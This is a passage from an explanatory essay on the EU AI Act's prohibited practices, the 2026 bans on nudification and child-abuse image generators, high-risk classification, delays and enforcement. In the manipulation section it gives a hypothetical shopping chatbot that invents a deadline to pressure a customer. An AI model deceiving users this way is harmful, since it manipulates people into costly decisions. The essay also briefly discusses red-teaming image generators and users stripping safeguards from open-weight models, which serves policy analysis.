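| Building face databases by untargeted scraping | The harm begins during collection | The collection is targeted |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Staff and students can't easily refuse, and the science is weak | A medical or safety purpose |
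| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexuality from biometric data | Right and wrong answers both expose people to discrimination | Labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired data |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Surveillance deters lawful activity even when it works badly | Authorised use for a listed purpose |

The ban on scraping facial images is the clearest case of a use banned without testing. It has no exceptions, and an inspector only has to find out how a company got its pictures. The harm begins while the company is collecting them, before there is a finished database to test. A larger and more accurate database would also let its owner identify more people who never agreed to it. In recital 43, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, the legislators objected that the practice adds to "the feeling of mass surveillance".

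The ban on crime prediction rests on a claim about rights. In recital 42, the legislators wrote that people should "always be judged on their actual behaviour". Like Asaro's claim that a human must decide whether to kill, this principle applies however accurate the model is. But the ban is narrow. Police may not use AI to predict from a man's age, address and personality that he will burgle a house, but they may use it to help assess a suspect whose fingerprints were found on the window. The Commission also says that the ban does not cover predictions about places, companies or administrative offences.

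Recital 44 of the EU AI Act gives two arguments against emotion recognition. The first is that there are "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems, partly because people in different cultures show emotions differently. These concerns amount to a low prior probability that any such system is acceptable, and better models could make them out of date. The second argument is the imbalance of power at work and in education, where an employee who objects to being monitored may lose their job. Because a system that read emotions perfectly would make this imbalance worse, the second argument is the better basis for a permanent ban.

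The two bans on manipulation and exploitation work differently. They are partly outcome prohibitions, because they apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Suppose a shopping chatbot invents a deadline to hurry a customer. The harm is probably not significant if the customer buys a €15 phone case, but it may well be if the customer takes out a €15,000 loan. A company can defend itself by showing that its system does little harm, which a defendant under a per se antitrust rule cannot do. An authority that wants to act before anyone is harmed will need evidence of how the system affects people, and it will usually have to test the system to get it.

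Applying the ban on social scoring also requires some judgement, because an authority may have to decide whether someone's treatment was "unjustified or disproportionate". But the authority can usually decide this from what happened to the person, without measuring how well the model works.

### Where judgement returns

The Commission says that applying Article 5 "will require a case-by-case assessment", and the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, repeats this advice in *Prohibited practices*. The ban can still be categorical, because the authority is mostly assessing whether a practice falls within it. The authority would need to test a model only to decide whether that model was good enough to be exempt.

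*Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) distinguishes absolute prohibitions from relative ones. The ban on emotion recognition is relative because it makes an exception for medical and safety reasons. For example, an employer might be able to give an autistic employee a tool that helps interpret colleagues' expressions. Illinois made no such exception when it banned therapists from using AI to detect emotions. Somebody has to police the EU's exception, since a call centre that wants to monitor its staff for stress has an obvious reason to describe this as a safety measure.

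The exceptions for live face recognition are much more elaborate. The ban covers only police and other law enforcement bodies, only in publicly accessible places, and only the use of a system, so companies may still sell one. Police may use it for three purposes:

- to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack;
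- to find a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, the country must have passed a law that permits such use. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, including the area and period it covers. In an emergency, the police may start at once but must apply for approval within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete everything they collected.

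The court judges each use of the system, not the model itself. It decides whether a search is necessary and proportionate, and Article 5 sets no maximum error rate. But the error rate matters a great deal. Suppose police look for one abducted child among 100,000 people who pass through a station in a day. If the system wrongly matches one face in 10,000, it will raise about 10 false alarms. If it wrongly matches one in 1,000, it will raise about 100, and the same search will disturb many more families. The Act limits the damage by forbidding any decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. Annex III also lists these systems as high-risk, so developers will eventually have to meet accuracy requirements, but the exceptions already apply and those requirements don't yet.

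The exceptions also show that the legislators did not treat freedom from live face recognition as a protected value. They thought the fixed harm of surveillance outweighed the benefit of, say, catching shoplifters, but not that of finding an abducted child.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an intelligence agency may use live face recognition without any of these steps. It also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. A developer may study manipulative techniques in a laboratory, so the bans do less to limit what people can learn. This exemption does not cover real-world trials. In one of the Commission's examples, a city recruits volunteers to test face recognition in the streets during carnival. The city must follow the Act's rules unless it uses a regulatory sandbox or the Act's special procedure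 for real-world tests.

### Two new bans and the test inside them

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans, which have applied since 2 December. The first prohibits selling or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The second prohibits selling or using one that makes child sexual abuse material. The main targets are "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a nude.

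These bans depend on safety measures for a large group of systems. A new paragraph, Article 5(1a), sets the conditions, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces it in full.

| Who | When either ban applies | Do safeguards matter? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider of a system meant to make such material | Always | No, except that an app for nude images of adults needs a reliable way to collect consent |
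| The provider of any other system that could foreseeably and repeatedly make it | When reasonable and adequate safeguards are missing | Yes |
| An organisation that uses a system | When it uses the system in order to make such material | No |

The first row is a categorical prohibition, while the second contains a test. A general image generator that can produce nudes of real people is illegal unless its safeguards are good enough, and nobody can tell whether they are without examining the system. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) describes missing safeguards as if they were a separate ground for the ban. But the regulation uses "and" to join missing safeguards with the foreseeable production of such images, so a system that can't foreseeably produce them doesn't need filters against them.

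The division makes sense because apps that exist to make fake nude images of strangers, such as DeepNude, have almost no good uses, while general image generators have many. If the EU had banned every generator that could be misused, it would have lost most of those benefits to prevent a harm that filters can reduce.

The standard for passing is vague, however. In recital 12, the European Parliament and Council list measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. They consider these measures adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material, but they give no number for "sufficiently". Suppose an authority tries 3,000 times to get a nude of a real person out of a generator and fails every time. By the rule of three, it can rule out a success rate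 above about 1 in 1,000. If users make a million similar attempts a month, a rate just below that would still produce nearly 1,000 images a month. Providers must also correct misuse that people report, so the assessment must continue after the product goes on sale.

When someone tests compliance with the second ban, a successful attempt to break the safeguards produces illegal material. The regulation makes an exception where national law offers a "without right" defence. Recital 13 extends this exception to evaluation and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) done to check compliance with the ban. But the defence depends on national law, so testers may be better protected in some countries than in others.

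The legislators took care not to ban harmless uses. The ban on intimate images excludes cartoons, images of people who don't exist, partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts, and edits that only change a picture's background or brightness. Doctors may also use AI to depict the body of a patient who can't consent, for example in an emergency.

### How a system becomes high-risk

A system can become high-risk in two ways. The first, under Article 6(1), is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already requires an outside body to check, such as a medical device or a lift. Under the 2026 changes, software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone.

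Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if it is intended for one of the uses in Annex III, regardless of which model it runs on. These uses fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

Article 6(3) then exempts systems on the Annex III list that pose no significant risk, for instance because they don't materially influence a decision. A system must also do one of four kinds of limited task. In hiring, it might:

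- put CVs into a common format, which is a narrow procedural task;
- improve the wording of a letter that a manager has already written;
- point out that a manager has marked this year's applicants differently from last year's;
- translate applicants' documents before anyone assesses them.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which is always high-risk. Profiling includes any automated use of personal data to evaluate things like someone's reliability or performance at work. Software that ranks applicants therefore remains high-risk even if a manager makes the final choice.

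Developers decide whether they qualify for the exemption. They must write down their reasoning and register the system, and an authority may ask to see the assessment, but they don't need approval first. The 2026 changes also shortened the registration form. Some developers may therefore be tempted to claim the exemption wrongly. The Commission estimated in 2021 that meeting and verifying the high-risk requirements costs up to about €14,500 for an average system. For a small company, the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. If the company turns over €2 million, that is €60,000. With these figures, wrongly claiming the exemption would save money on average unless the authority caught about a quarter of those who did it and fined them the maximum. This leaves out lost sales and damage to the company's reputation, which could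 easily matter more than the fine.

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on this by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft on 19 May, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. Developers who must choose between the exemption and the full requirements are therefore working from a draft that may still change.

Calling high-risk uses "tested" is also generous. Of the uses in Annex III, only the biometric ones can currently involve an outside assessment body. In the other seven areas, developers check their own systems against measures and thresholds they consider suitable for the purpose. This is stricter than the self-assessment without any standard that Schwab and colleagues often found, because developers must document the tests and authorities can fine them. But it is much less strict than the eye disease trial, which had fixed pass marks.

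### Why the tests came later than the bans

The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The bans already in force continued to apply.

| Rules | Start | Time from entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans | February 2025 | 6 months |
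| High-risk uses in Annex III | December 2027 | 40 months |
| High-risk products | August 2028 | 48 months |
| Two new bans | December 2026 | 4 months |

The legislators blamed the delay on missing technical standards, missing guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. Putting these in place is part of the fixed cost K of a testing regime, and the table suggests that K includes years as well as money. The gap overstates how long this work takes, because it also reflects a wish to spare companies expense.

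The bans took effect quickly partly because the EU introduced them unfinished. The Commission published its guidelines two days after the bans began to apply, and authorities could not impose fines for another six months. Even so, a company can obey a ban on emotion recognition at work by switching the software off, whereas it can't meet a technical standard until someone has written it.

The EU also chose to permit high-risk uses while it built the tests. In the running example, deploying every model untested has an expected value of −1.40 per model, so a regulator with those beliefs should have imposed a moratorium until the tests were ready. The case for permitting these uses is that laws on discrimination and data protection already exclude some of the worst systems, and a moratorium would have forced many employers and banks to stop using the rest.

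The delay gives developers a reason to launch before the rules start. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, and one unit on the market is enough to exempt every later unit of the same model. A developer who launches in November 2027 can therefore keep selling an unchanged system without meeting the requirements. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030.

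### Changing the lists

The two lists also differ in how easily the EU can change them. The Commission can itself amend Annex III through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Under Article 7, it can add a use in one of the eight areas if the risk is at least as great as for the uses already there, and it can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk. It can also change the conditions for the Article 6(3) exemption by delegated act.

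The Commission cannot amend Article 5 by delegated act. It must review the bans regularly, but only a new law can add or lift one. This makes a ban a firmer commitment than a place on the high-risk list. The drawback is that a ban cannot be changed quickly in response to new evidence. If researchers showed that emotion recognition had become reliable and harmless in classrooms, the Commission could only propose that the legislators lift the ban.

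The EU can add a ban quickly when most people agree. The Parliament adopted its position on the new bans on 16 June 2026, the Council approved the law on 29 June, and the bans applied just over five months later.

### Enforcement so far

There is little public evidence about how well authorities have enforced the eight older bans, and some of the authorities are very new. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, and NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the Irish AI Office was five months old in December 2026. By then, the first bans had applied for 22 months.

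More is known about the ban on nudification apps, though only from its first day. Researchers at the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten leading sites were still online that afternoon. The tenth, which was subject to Estonian law, seemed to be gone. The ten sites had received over 38 million visits in October, including more than six million from the EU. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". One afternoon is too short to judge the law, but the result shows that most of these sites did not shut down merely because they had become illegal.

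On the first day of the ban, the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, rather than the AI Act. This may be more practical, since the app stores are few, large and easy to reach, while many nudification sites are small and offshore. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the AI Act's bans, and people can complain to them or go to court.

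Anyone who breaks a ban in Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, points out that for small and medium-sized companies the maximum is the lower of the two figures. A nudification site with a turnover of €1 million could therefore pay at most €70,000. If it made more than that in profit from European visitors before being caught, the fine alone would not deter it.

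### Complaints that the bans are too narrow and too vague

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Targeted and Ignored* that the EU's new bans leave gaps. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. Only eight appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which show a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to a nudification tool. Such a page may contain no AI system, so a ban on AI systems probably doesn't cover it. They want the EU to cover these pages too, and to make app stores, payment companies and website hosts check whom they serve.

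They also want the ban to cover the misuse of models with openly available weights. A developer may release an image model with adequate safeguards, and a user may remove them. Under the new rules, the developer isn't responsible if removing them takes "significant technical modification", and the Act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The European Commission thinks that a crime can't count as purely personal, so the Act may still cover someone who makes illegal images. But an authority would first have to find that person, and would gain little from using the Act if prosecutors could already bring criminal charges.

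Other objections concern the exceptions. Civil liberties groups such as European Digital Rights campaigned unsuccessfully for a complete ban on face recognition in public places. Their best argument is that once a city has cameras that can recognise faces, only the authorisation procedure stops the police from using them more widely, and a government could quietly weaken that procedure. Defenders of the exceptions can reply that a complete ban might not last beyond the first kidnapping in which the police had the cameras but were not allowed to use them.

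Companies complain that they can't tell what the bans cover. The Commission took about 135 pages to explain eight of them, and its explanation isn't binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer of a persuasive sales chatbot must guess when persuasion becomes manipulation and when harm becomes significant. If the developer guesses cautiously, the ban will also keep out products that legislators never meant to prohibit.

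Both complaints are partly justified, though mostly for different bans. The vague bans are those that depend on the amount of harm, such as the bans on manipulation and exploitation. The bans with gaps tend to be worded more precisely. For example, the word "solely" in the ban on crime prediction makes it fairly clear what a police force has to add to avoid the ban. The new ban on intimate images has both problems, because it doesn't cover the gateway pages and leaves "adequate" safeguards undefined. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the new bans, and companies and campaigners can comment until 8 January 2027.
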